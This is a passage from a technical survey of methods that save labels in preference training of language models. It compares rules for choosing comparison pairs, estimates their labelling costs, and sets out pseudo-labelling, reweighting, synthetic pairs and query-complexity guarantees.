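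ActiveDPO did worse than random choice in seven of nine combinations of policy and dataset, and APO did worse in five. Part of the reason may be how Vu and colleagues counted labels. These two older methods needed a separate label for every quality of each selected pair, so 300 labels covered 150 pairs with two qualities and only 60 with five. Random choice and OGC-DPO could use each label on a different pair. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs would be fairer if a rater can judge all the qualities at once.

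In mathematics, rules based on entropy and margins have done better. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in four rounds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy solved 23.5% of the problems at the start. After four rounds it solved 34.6% with random selection, 36.6% with a rule based on entropy, 37.3% with one based on preference certainty (the size of the margin) and 39.4% with both combined. The combined rule reached 35.9% after three rounds, already above random selection's final score, so it saved about a quarter of the labels. But on the harder MATH problems, random selection was slightly ahead of all three rules after the first round. *CoAct*'s own method reached 43.6% on GSM8K, but it also trains on pairs that the model labels itself, so its lead isn't due to selection alone.

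### Why the experiments disagree

The most likely reason for the negative result is the rule for choosing pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and its second step picks the pairs with the largest implicit margins. Yang and colleagues found that this did worse than random choice, though their experiments used a different policy and oracle. Nobody has tried choosing small margins instead in the setup of Oh and colleagues, so it remains a conjecture that they would have beaten random pairs there. Oh and colleagues also didn't test the rule's entropy step separately. It may have contributed to the negative result, although choosing by entropy alone helped Xu and colleagues with school mathematics.

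There is some further support for choosing comparisons with small margins. Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms, which favour near-ties, needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets, although the task was ranking responses, not training a policy.

Melikidze and colleagues did succeed by choosing pairs with wide predicted gaps, but their responses came from 30 models of very different quality, so a wide predicted gap probably reflected a real difference most of the time. Pairing the responses that the judge itself rated best and worst also trained a much better policy than random pairs, which confirms that real gaps help DPO in this setting. Among one policy's own responses, the implicit reward is a poor guide to quality, and more than a third of Yang and colleagues' large-margin predictions were wrong. They also found that large margins tended to come with a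 large KL divergence from the starting policy, so choosing pairs by large margin may partly select responses on which the policy has drifted.

This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. A team could test it by running DeltaUCB on sixteen responses from a single policy and comparing it with random pairs from the same sixteen.

Better uncertainty estimates alone don't explain the disagreement. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, all the rules that used uncertainty relied on the same kind of ensemble, yet their gains for the policy ranged from 1.6 to 12.7 points. Infomax did worse than random choice there, while Asghari and colleagues, who trained a separate reward model, credit the same idea with part of their tenfold saving. Infomax also looked better in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment when its data trained a reward model, although its 1.9-point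 lead over random choice fell just short of their threshold. Uncertain pairs may therefore suit reward models and wide-gap pairs may suit DPO, but so far this pattern comes from experiments that differ in many other ways.

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. Modern models may learn so much in pretraining that they need little further steering, which leaves selection little to improve. Or the current policy's responses may already be such good training material that random pairs are hard to beat. Their experiments didn't vary either factor. The first explanation can't hold generally, because Melikidze and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues both got large gains from selection with 8-billion-parameter models. The second is more plausible, because the random baseline differs between experiments. Oh and colleagues drew both responses from the policy they were training. In the experiment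 that drew responses from 30 other models, two random responses may both be mediocre, and neither may resemble anything the policy would write, so random choice may have been easier to beat.

For a team that trains in rounds on its own policy's responses, the most relevant positive evidence comes from choosing comparisons with small margins and from an experiment by Singhal and colleagues that chose prompts by ensemble disagreement. Both methods beat random choice with the same number of labels or the same share of prompts. This evidence justifies trying such a rule, but expecting a sixfold saving would be optimistic.

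### When selection pays for itself

Oh and colleagues timed one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them, using one Nvidia H200 processor. The cycle took 8.95 seconds with random choice and 180.93 seconds with their rule, a 20.2-fold overhead that they consider hard to justify. They are right if the rule doesn't improve the policy, but if it does, the extra cost per label matters more than the ratio, because computation may be a small part of the total cost.

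Let $c$ be the full cost of a label under random choice, including computation, and $e$ the extra computation per label that selection needs. If random choice needs $n_r$ labels to reach some quality and selection needs $n_s$, selection is cheaper when $n_s(c+e)<n_r\,c$, or

$$1-\frac{n_s}{n_r}>\frac{e}{c+e}.$$

The left side is the share of labels saved. If the processor rents for 4 dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle. Oh and colleagues define a cycle as covering a batch but also give the times as seconds per query, so the table shows the share of labels that selection has to save under both readings.

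| Price of a label | If a cycle covers one label | If a cycle covers 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent, from a model | 91% | 23% |
| 50 cents, from a rater | 27% | 0.6% |
| 10 dollars, from an expert | 1.9% | 0.03% |

A team that needs 10,000 random labels at 50 cents each would spend about 5,100 dollars, including computation, under the more expensive reading. If a rule for choosing comparisons halves the number of labels, the total falls to about 3,500 dollars. If the rule saves no labels, the team pays about 1,900 dollars extra for the same policy. The main risk with human labels is therefore that the rule doesn't work. If the labels come from a model and are very cheap, even a good rule may cost more to run than it saves.

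Chosen labels can also cost more than random ones. Yang and colleagues assume that every label costs the same, but they note that some pairs are harder to judge, and small-margin pairs may well be among them. If raters take 50% longer on these pairs, a 50-cent label becomes a 75-cent label. The share of labels that selection must save to break even then rises from 27% to 46%, or from 0.6% to 34% with 64 labels per cycle. A team that pays by the hour should time its raters on both chosen and random pairs before it commits to a selection rule.

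Generating many candidate responses is the other large expense. Melikidze and colleagues say their method mainly saves annotation and takes a lot of computation. If 10,000 chosen labels replace 60,000 random ones at 50 cents each, the team saves 25,000 dollars, or 2.50 dollars for each prompt it still labels. Each of these prompts needs 28 more responses than under random choice, so selection saves money if a response costs less than about 9 cents, as it easily can with open models. With labels at 1 cent, the limit falls to about 0.2 cents per response, and long responses from large models could cost more. A team that only wants to run DPO on common tasks should also price pairing a large model's response with a small model's, which takes two responses per prompt and no labels.

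## Getting more training signal from each label

A team can try to get more from the labels it has bought by letting a model label further pairs, skipping queries whose answers look predictable, reweighting old labels, or generating artificial pairs. These methods add no information about what raters prefer. Each relies on an assumption, such as that a model's confident predictions are correct, and saves labels only to the extent that the assumption holds.

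### Training a judge on a few labels

A small number of oracle judgements may be enough to train a usable judge. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,700 oracle queries to train a judge that then labelled about 15,000 response pairs. The policy, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, wrote four responses to each new prompt. A GPT model acted as the oracle and rated 1,700 of these responses from 0 to 5, so each query returned a score instead of a preference label. A second Llama 2 model learned to imitate the ratings and scored the remaining responses. The highest- and lowest-rated responses to each prompt then formed a pair for DPO.

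When the team chose the 1,700 responses at random, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose 1.2 points from 3.2%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose 1.0 point from 43.1%. Using the oracle's ratings directly, without training a judge, gave an improvement of less than 0.1 points. Choosing more varied prompts raised the two gains to about 1.3 points each, but results varied by around half a point between runs, so this extra gain could be due to chance.

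These ratings were on-policy because the policy had written the responses. In an off-policy variant, the oracle rated about 3,000 responses from the public conversations that had supplied the fine-tuning examples. Most of these were good, so a training set balanced between good and bad responses contained only 200 ratings. The off-policy judge raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate by 0.8 points and barely changed its MMLU score. When each judge was trained on 200 ratings, the off-policy judge lowered the policy's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 5.7 points, while the on-policy judge raised it by 1.3.

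More ratings did not always help. With random selection, the AlpacaEval gain fell from 1.4 points at 1,200 queries to 0.9 at 4,800, although the judge's accuracy kept improving. Chen and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, but the drop is no larger than the variation between runs.

The main risk is that the judge repeats the same mistake across thousands of pairs, and taking the highest of four scores favours responses that the judge overrates. An ordinary reward model has the same weakness. It already scores new responses during policy training, so a separate labelling step mainly helps teams that use DPO.

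### Querying only when the model is unsure

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the policy decide pair by pair whether it needs the oracle. Their method, ADPO, computes the implicit reward margin $m$ of each pair and compares it with a threshold $\Gamma$:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{the oracle's choice} & \text{if } |m|<\Gamma,\\ \text{the response with the higher implicit reward} & \text{if } |m|\ge\Gamma.\end{cases}$$

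(The paper prints the two inequalities the other way round, but its explanation and query counts match this version.) A pseudo-label is a label taken from the model's own prediction. With $\Gamma=1.5$, ADPO uses a pseudo-label only when the model gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning. The margins start at zero, so ADPO queries every pair at first and fewer pairs as the margins grow.

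Ji and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter policy with about 62,000 pairs from a public dataset. The average score covers six benchmarks, including the two shown separately.

| Method | Queries | Average | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.3 | 27.9 | 40.4 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma=1.0$ | 16,000 | 58.1 | 20.4 | 48.4 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma=1.3$ | 24,000 | 58.6 | 24.4 | 47.6 |
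| ADPO, $\Gamma=1.5$ | 32,000 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 45.5 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma=1.8$ | 43,000 | 58.8 | 29.3 | 43.2 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.7 | 29.7 | 41.9 |

With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO did slightly better than full DPO and used 48% fewer queries. But DPO had almost reached its final score after 35,700 queries, so stopping it there would have saved 42% of the queries. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the other five benchmarks, it scored 0.3 points lower than DPO on average. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are a weak measure of how well the policy matches the oracle's preferences.

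The pseudo-labels do affect the result. When Ji and colleagues discarded the confident pairs instead of labelling them, the average was only about 58.5, with 38,000 to 43,000 queries. But relying on pseudo-labels too much seems to have been harmful. At the lowest threshold, the mathematics score fell well below that of the untrained policy. (Their mathematical guarantee is for a different algorithm and doesn't cover ADPO.)

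Under the DPO loss, a pseudo-label at a margin of 1.5 pushes the policy further towards its existing prediction with a weight of 0.18. If that prediction is wrong, the pseudo-label takes the place of an oracle label that would have corrected the policy with a weight of 0.82. Pseudo-labels also widen the margins, so more pairs pass the threshold and fewer are queried, whether or not the policy has become more accurate. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement, as AERO does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

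### Sending some confident answers to the oracle

CoAct, the method of Xu and colleagues, spends half of its queries on cases where the model seems confident. The model solves each problem eight times, and its consistency is the share of attempts that reach the most common final answer. A response with that answer becomes the provisional winner of a pair, and one with the rarest answer becomes the loser. In each round, CoAct then divides the work as follows:

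| Consistency | Sent to the oracle | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The 150 least consistent | Left out of training |
| At or above the threshold | The 150 least similar to problems the oracle has confirmed as correctly solved | Trained on with the model's own label |

The threshold is four of eight attempts for mathematics and five of eight for physics. CoAct measures similarity by the distance between the model's internal representations of the problems. The model also writes new problems that resemble the confirmed ones, and labels them itself if it solves them consistently.

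On GSM8K, the oracle found errors in 83% of the confident cases that CoAct picked by distance in the fourth round. The error rate was 70% for the least consistent cases from the same group and considerably lower for random picks. Picking by distance therefore finds many of the confident mistakes that ADPO would train on.

After four rounds of 300 queries each, Llama 3 reached 36.4% on GSM8K using only the oracle's labels. Adding the self-labelled pairs raised this to 41.2%, and the new problems raised it to 43.6%. On the harder MATH problems, the self-labelled pairs alone added only 0.2 points. Self-labelling needs a model that is already right fairly often, and Llama 3 had solved just 4.6% of these problems before training. After one round on MATH, CoAct scored 8.5% and random selection 11.4%, but CoAct was ahead by the third round.

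Xu and colleagues estimate how much the self-labelled pairs are worth. If $n_o$ is the number of correct oracle labels, $n_s$ the number of self-labelled pairs and $\varepsilon$ the share of self-labels that are wrong, the effective number of labels is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n_o+n_s(1-2\varepsilon)^2.$$

GPT-5 agreed with about 80% of the provisional labels for Llama 3 on GSM8K. At an error rate of $\varepsilon=0.2$, 700 self-labelled pairs would add 252 effective labels to the 300 from the oracle, but at $\varepsilon=0.4$ they would add only 28.

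This estimate is too generous. The paper's derivation shows that a noisy label is worth at most $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one, but its theorem gives this limit as the exact value. The limit is exact when the oracle is equally likely to choose either response. If the oracle would choose the same response 95% of the time, a label with a 20% error rate is worth about 0.10 of a clean one, not 0.36. The formula also assumes random errors, but a model that handles percentages incorrectly will make the same mistake in many problems, and training on more self-labelled pairs will reinforce it.

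CoAct's division of work is also hard to apply to most preference data. Replies to the panicking speaker, for example, have no final answer to count, so a team would need some other measure of consistency. The oracle in these experiments was also GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, not a person.

### Reweighting old labels

As the policy changes, its responses become less like the labelled ones. This matters most when the reward model is too small to be accurate on all responses, because it then fits the labelled ones best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* weights each label by how much more or less likely the policy has become to produce that pair of responses.

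Suppose the starting policy $\pi_0$ wrote both responses independently and the current policy is $\pi$. Let $\ell$ be the average loss on a pair over the oracle's possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by the starting policy's probabilities gives

$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\ell=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)\,w\,\ell,\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

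The left side is the loss on the current policy's pairs, and the right side is a weighted loss on pairs the team has already labelled. The oracle's preferences don't appear in the importance weight $w$, because they don't depend on which policy generated the pair.

Suppose the replies to the panicking speaker fall into three types, and the ratio is the same for every wording within a type:

| Reply | Starting policy | Current policy | Ratio |
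|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Short and warm | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Four paragraphs of reassurance | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Of 1,000 labels, about 400 compare a curt reply with a short warm one. Each has a weight of $0.2\times1=0.2$, so together they count as 80 labels. About 80 others compare a short warm reply with a long one, and with a weight of 5 they count as 400. The team would expect these weighted counts from 1,000 pairs written by the current policy.

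However, about ten pairs contain two long replies, and each of these pairs has a weight of 25. Their labels make up a quarter of the total weight, so a few rater errors among them would matter a lot. The usual estimate of the effective number of labels is $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. The average squared ratio for one response is 2.92, which gives $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=2.92^2\approx8.5$ for a pair, so the 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 117 labels on the current policy's responses.

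The effective number of labels falls quickly as the policy moves away from the starting one. The average weight is 1, so the variance is $\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1$. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]\ge e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the current policy from the starting one. The effective number is therefore at most $n\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For 100,000 labels, this limit is about 13,500 at a divergence of 1, about 250 at 3 and about 5 at 5. Wolf and colleagues' policies reached divergences of 50 to 200, where exact weights would be useless.

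The paper uses exact weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where they worked well. For language models, it caps each weight at 10 and then raises it to the power 0.001. This controls the variance but removes almost all of the correction, because no final weight can exceed 1.002 and even a raw weight of $e^{-50}$ becomes 0.95.

The method still improved results on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Standard training beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons, and three stages of training with a reweighted reward model raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The extra reward-model training increased the running time by about a fifth. The method also measures the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the starting policy, which may explain part of the gain. In a single-run comparison, standard training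 scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

Most of the gain at two stages therefore seems to come from the moving penalty, which resembles the moving anchor of Asghari and colleagues. The remaining gap of about one point could be due to chance, since the win rate varied from 70.0% to 74.3% with no clear pattern when the exponent changed. The paper doesn't report a run that refits the reward model with equal weights, so the effect of reweighting alone is unknown.

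Even exact weights give no information about responses that no label covers. Suppose the starting policy makes a joke in one reply out of 100,000, and the current policy does so in half of its replies. Ten thousand labels cover 20,000 replies and will most likely include no jokes, so there are no labels on jokes to reweight. If a joke appears, its label gets a weight in the tens of thousands.

Reweighting is more practical between neighbouring rounds, when the policy has changed only a little. A team that pools labels from several rounds should save the probability of each response as the policy generates it, because the formula uses the probabilities under the policy that generated the pair.

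### Synthetic pairs without text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create extra preference pairs without generating any text. Their method, LENS, starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each prompt and response. A variational autoencoder, a small network, learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. LENS adds random noise to the compressed version and decodes the result into a new embedding, which keeps the original's label of "preferred" or "rejected". A small reward model then learns from both the original and synthetic embeddings.

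If LENS makes three copies of each response in a labelled pair, combining the originals and copies yields $4\times4=16$ pairs from one label. Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 labelled pairs and report that LENS produced better reward models than synthetic text did and generated the data 18 times faster. Its generator has about half a million parameters.

They also prove that, under some conditions, the ranking is likely to survive if the noise is small. If $m$ is the true reward margin of the original pair and $\hat m$ that of the synthetic one, then with high probability

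$$\hat m\ge m-c_1\sigma\sqrt d-c_2\epsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $d$ the number of compressed dimensions, $\epsilon$ the reconstruction error, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If the two subtracted terms add up to 0.4, a pair with a margin of 1 keeps a margin of at least 0.6, but a pair with a margin of 0.2 may end up with the wrong winner. LENS is therefore riskier for the close comparisons that many acquisition rules select.

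Any rater error also carries over to all sixteen pairs, and nobody can check the synthetic pairs by reading them, because their embeddings don't correspond to any text. The paper's pairing formula also allows a preferred response to one prompt to be paired with a rejected response to another. A team should pair only responses to the same prompt, since preference labels don't show how rewards compare between prompts. In effect, LENS trains the reward model to give similar rewards to responses close to a labelled one. This can reduce overfitting when labels are scarce, but noisy copies of a short, warm reply won't show whether raters would like four paragraphs of reassurance.

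### When a fresh label is worth more

Fresh labels help most when the policy has moved to responses that the old labels don't cover. By the estimate above, at a KL divergence of 3, about 250 labels on the current policy's responses are worth at least as much as 100,000 old ones with exact weights. This estimate exaggerates the advantage over ordinary pooling, because a reward model can also learn general patterns from responses the policy no longer gives.

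New labels from raters are also more useful when a model is confidently wrong, but mixing them with the model's own labels can waste them. Suppose a judge model has labelled 900 pairs and always ranked four paragraphs of reassurance above a short, warm reply. The team then buys 100 labels on similar pairs, and raters choose the short reply 90 times. The long reply still wins 910 of the 1,000 comparisons in the combined data. The team should instead retrain the judge on the raters' labels alone and then use it to relabel the 900 pairs.

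A team can check whether a model's labels are reliable by sending the oracle a random sample of the pairs on which the model is confident. With 200 queries and a true agreement rate of 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 2 percentage points. If the model's confidence averages 95% but the oracle agrees only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident, and the team should raise the confidence threshold or query more of these pairs. It should repeat this check after each round.

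Whether self-labelling is worthwhile also depends on the price of a label. Even if errors are random, matching one clean label takes about three self-labelled pairs with a 20% error rate, and often more. Self-labelling is a good deal when a human label costs 50 cents or more. If the oracle is a model whose labels cost less than a cent each, buying the label is usually simpler and safer.

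## Mathematical guarantees on the number of queries

Theorists prove how many queries are enough, or the minimum that any method needs, for every problem that satisfies a list of assumptions. The experiments in earlier sections instead measured savings for particular models, prompts and oracles.

### Reward as a weighted sum of features

Most of these results treat preference training as a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner gets feedback only on the options it tries. Here, the learner receives a prompt (the context) at each step, picks two responses (the duel), and may query the oracle about them. The oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\psi(x,y)$, as in optimal design. The learner knows the $d$ features $\psi$ and must learn the $d$ weights $\theta^*$.

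Many theorems bound the regret, which adds up how far the learner's responses fall short of the best ones over $T$ steps:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(x_t,y_t^*)-r(x_t,y_t)\big].$$

The query complexity is the number of steps at which the learner queries the oracle. Regret includes bad responses shown during training, but a team that pays its raters doesn't mind showing them bad responses. A regret bound is still useful to such a team. If the average regret is 0.1 per step, a policy picked at random from those used during training also falls short of the best policy by 0.1 on average.

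Keeping regret low and finding a good final policy can require different ways of exploring. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that repeatedly draws random reward weights and trains a policy on them. To keep regret low, it draws the weights around the current estimate. If only the final policy matters, it draws them around zero, so the policies explore where the reward is uncertain. These policies may perform very badly during training, but the final policy, trained on the average of the estimates, is provably good.

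### Why halving the error takes four times as many labels

If a team queries the same pair $n$ times and the better response wins with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated reward margin is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For the warm and curt replies to the panicking speaker, $p=0.73$, so the standard error is 0.23 after 100 labels and 0.11 after 400.

The argument for $d$ features is similar. Write $z$ for the difference between two responses' features and let $H=\lambda I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top$ be the information matrix of the labelled pairs. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate fitted to the labels, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error in any predicted margin:

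$$\big|z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}.$$

The second factor measures the combined error in all the weights, scaled by how precisely the labels determine them. Apart from logarithms and constants, it stays around $\sqrt d$ regardless of the number of labels. The first factor shrinks as labels accumulate in the direction $z$. If the team spreads $n$ labels evenly over $d$ perpendicular directions, the first factor is at most about $\sqrt{\kappa d/n}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ for any pair. The product is then at most about $d\sqrt{\kappa/n}$, so on the order of $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$.

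If the team always queries the pair with the largest uncertainty, it gets good coverage even when the labels aren't spread perfectly evenly. In the simpler matrix $V$, which leaves out the weights $p(1-p)$, each label multiplies the determinant by $1+z^\top V^{-1}z$. If feature differences are no longer than 1, the determinant after $n$ labels is at most $(\lambda+n/d)^d$, so these multipliers can't stay far above 1, and the average of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ over the queries falls roughly as $d\log n/n$. This bound also covers the other pairs, because each was at least as certain as the pair queried at the time.

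If the errors in the predicted margins are small, the policy is also good. When the policy prefers a worse response, the predicted margin has the wrong sign, so the lost reward is at most the error in that margin.

Random pairs give the same square-root rate if they cover all the directions. Careful selection lowers the number of labels in these bounds by a factor that depends on the problem. Nothing in the bounds suggests that this saving keeps growing with the budget, as it does in Asghari and colleagues' projection of a thousandfold saving.

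### When random prompts miss a direction

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a guarantee for its method, APO, which picks the prompt and pair of responses with the largest uncertainty. The final policy's shortfall is at most about $d\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ on every prompt, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. The guarantee assumes fixed and bounded features, bounded weights and a free choice of prompts.

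They also construct a problem in which choosing prompts at random fails. There are $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by $\alpha/2$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The feature difference is $(1,0)$ for $N-1$ of the prompts and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the remaining one.

Suppose $N$ is 10,000 and a team labels 1,000 random prompts. Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\log(N-1)\approx18.4$, which makes the better response win almost every time. There is about an 82% chance that the team never draws the odd prompt and that every label favours the better response. The best-fitting weights of the allowed size are then $(\alpha,0)$. These weights rank the responses correctly on 9,999 prompts but wrongly on the odd one, which loses 9.2 in reward. APO would query one prompt of each kind with its first two labels. If both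 labels favour the better response, the same fitting procedure gives exactly the true weights.

This is a valid warning about rare prompts, but the failure depends on measuring the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The result doesn't show that randomly chosen prompts give a poor policy on average, and good average performance is the usual aim in a budget problem.

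Das and colleagues also tested a batched version of APO. On film reviews with a small GPT-2 policy, its reward model was more accurate with 5% of the labels than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's public preference data, a policy trained with 2,000 labels selected by APO beat one trained with 2,000 randomly selected labels 60% of the time. Das and colleagues had built the training set for this second test mostly from near-ties and expected random selection to do badly on it. The later tests by Vu and colleagues were less favourable to APO.

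### Queries that stop once the answers are clear

Ji and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries that doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive. Their algorithm APPO, the theoretical counterpart of ADPO, queries the oracle only if the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$ of the pair exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$. Each query multiplies the determinant of $V$ by at least $1+\Gamma^2$, so the number of queries is at most on the order of $d/\Gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

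The threshold has to be low enough that the unqueried pairs can't lead to a wrong choice. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in reward, on any prompt, between the best response and one that isn't equally good. An unqueried margin has an error of up to about $\sqrt d\,\Gamma$, so $\Gamma$ must be around $\Delta/\sqrt d$. This gives

$$\text{queries}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right),\qquad \text{regret}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right),$$

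where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in either bound, whereas an earlier query bound grew with its cube.

The main weakness is the dependence on the gap $\Delta$. APPO must be given $\Delta$ in advance or find it by trying several values, and $\Delta$ must be above zero. With 100 features and a gap of 0.5, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 40,000. If one prompt has two excellent answers that differ by 0.05, $d^2/\Delta^2$ rises to 4 million, even though choosing the slightly worse answer would hardly matter.

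This guarantee is compatible with the result, cited by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, that regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires at least on the order of $T$ queries in the worst case. The worst case includes problems whose gap shrinks as the number of steps grows. For a gap of $1/\sqrt T$, APPO's bound becomes $d^2T$, which is also at least of order $T$.

APPO also draws one of its two responses uniformly from all possible responses. For a language model, that response would be a meaningless string of tokens. Das and colleagues criticise an earlier method for the same problem, because the other response would nearly always win and the label would provide little information.

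### Spending labels on the close pairs

Zhao and Jun study a different target, which is to predict the better response correctly for every pair in a fixed collection. Let $m_z=z^\top\theta^*$ be a pair's true margin and $w$ the share of queries that goes to each pair. With $H_w=\sum_z w_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$, the difficulty of a collection is

$$\rho^*=\min_w\;\max_z\;\frac{z^\top H_w^{-1}z}{m_z^2}.$$

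The fraction compares the uncertainty about a pair with its margin. The pair with the largest fraction determines how many labels the collection needs, and the best allocation makes that fraction as small as possible. The paper's first algorithm needs on the order of $\rho^*$ labels, apart from logarithms and some other terms.

In an example with 100 pairs that each test a separate feature, 99 pairs have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.1. A rule that makes all the estimates equally precise has to measure every margin to within 0.1, which gives a value of about 50,800 in place of $\rho^*$. The best allocation puts 44% of its queries on the close pair and divides the rest among the other 99, which gives a $\rho^*$ of about 900. Both values are multiplied by the same factor to reach the desired confidence, so the best allocation needs about 56 times fewer queries.

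Their second, simpler algorithm queries the pair for which the half-width of the confidence interval minus the absolute value of the estimated margin is largest. This difference is 0.3 for an interval from −0.3 to 0.7, and −1 for an interval from 1 to 5, where the sign of the margin is already clear. Zhao and Jun prove that in problems like the example, this algorithm needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest margin, compared with $d/\varepsilon^2$ for a rule based only on uncertainty.

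They also prove that if no true margin exceeds $B$, every method that reliably ranks all the pairs needs at least $8\,\sigma(B)(1-\sigma(B))\,\rho^*$ labels, times a factor that depends on the required confidence. For $B=3$ this is $0.36\rho^*$, so no method can improve much on the main term of the algorithm's label count. For $B=10$ it is $0.0004\rho^*$, which rules out very little. The lower bound also doesn't match the other terms in the label count.

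When the goal is to train a policy, it may not be worth spending 44% of the budget on the close pair, since ranking it wrongly loses only 0.1 in reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the policy trained on it.

### Good responses that the policy never gives

The results so far assume that the learner can pick any response, but a language model usually has to generate a response before anyone can label it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling from the current policy can fail for this reason. When the KL coefficient $\beta$ is small, there is a problem with only two responses in which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels.

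For example, suppose the best reply to the panicking speaker asks which slide worries them most. This reply has a reward of 1, and all other replies count as a single response with a reward of 0. Let $\beta=0.01$, and suppose the starting policy asks this question with probability $e^{-12.5}$, or once in 268,000 replies. The best policy asks it almost every time. Its KL penalty is $0.01\times12.5=0.125$, so its objective is 0.875, while the starting policy's is almost 0.

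Online DPO samples two responses for each label, so it draws 40,000 responses for 20,000 labels. There is an 86% chance that none of them asks the question. In that case, every pair contains the same response twice, so the labels carry no information and the policy doesn't change. More rounds don't help, because each one samples from the same policy.

The size of the problem depends heavily on $\beta$. The formula $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ gives 134,000 labels at $\beta=0.01$ but 259 at 0.02 and 6 at 0.05. A small $\beta$ makes it worthwhile to switch to a very rare response, so there are more worthwhile responses that the policy could miss. Using extra computation to sample sixteen responses per query lowers the chance of never seeing the question from 86% to 30%, although the acquisition rule still has to select it.

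Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

The responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the starting policy. Minimising this term makes them less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses. Each query compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. In the example, the policy starts to ask about the slides, and the oracle then labels these responses as better.

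XPO is guaranteed to reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $C\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring factors that depend on the reward range. Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, which must include the best one, and $|\Pi|$ is its size. The coverability $C$ is the smallest factor within which a single distribution over responses can cover all of these policies. In the example, a distribution that gives each response half the time covers them within a factor of 2, while the starting policy covers them only within a factor of about 268,000. Earlier guarantees depended on the starting policy's factor. The proof assumes that each update minimises the loss exactly, which is hard to do, especially at the small values of $\beta$ where exploration matters.

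A team may already own labels that cover some of the rare responses. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends XPO to use them. At every step, the method queries the oracle about one new pair, adds a fixed number of old labelled pairs and trains on both. The paper proves that this can take fewer labels than using either source alone, even if the old labels are too poor to train a good policy by themselves. For instance, if another model wrote the old responses and often asked about the slides, online exploration wouldn't have to discover that reply. The result assumes that old labels are cheap, and it doesn't show how to divide a single budget between labels collected in advance and labels collected during training.

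### What theory implies about rounds

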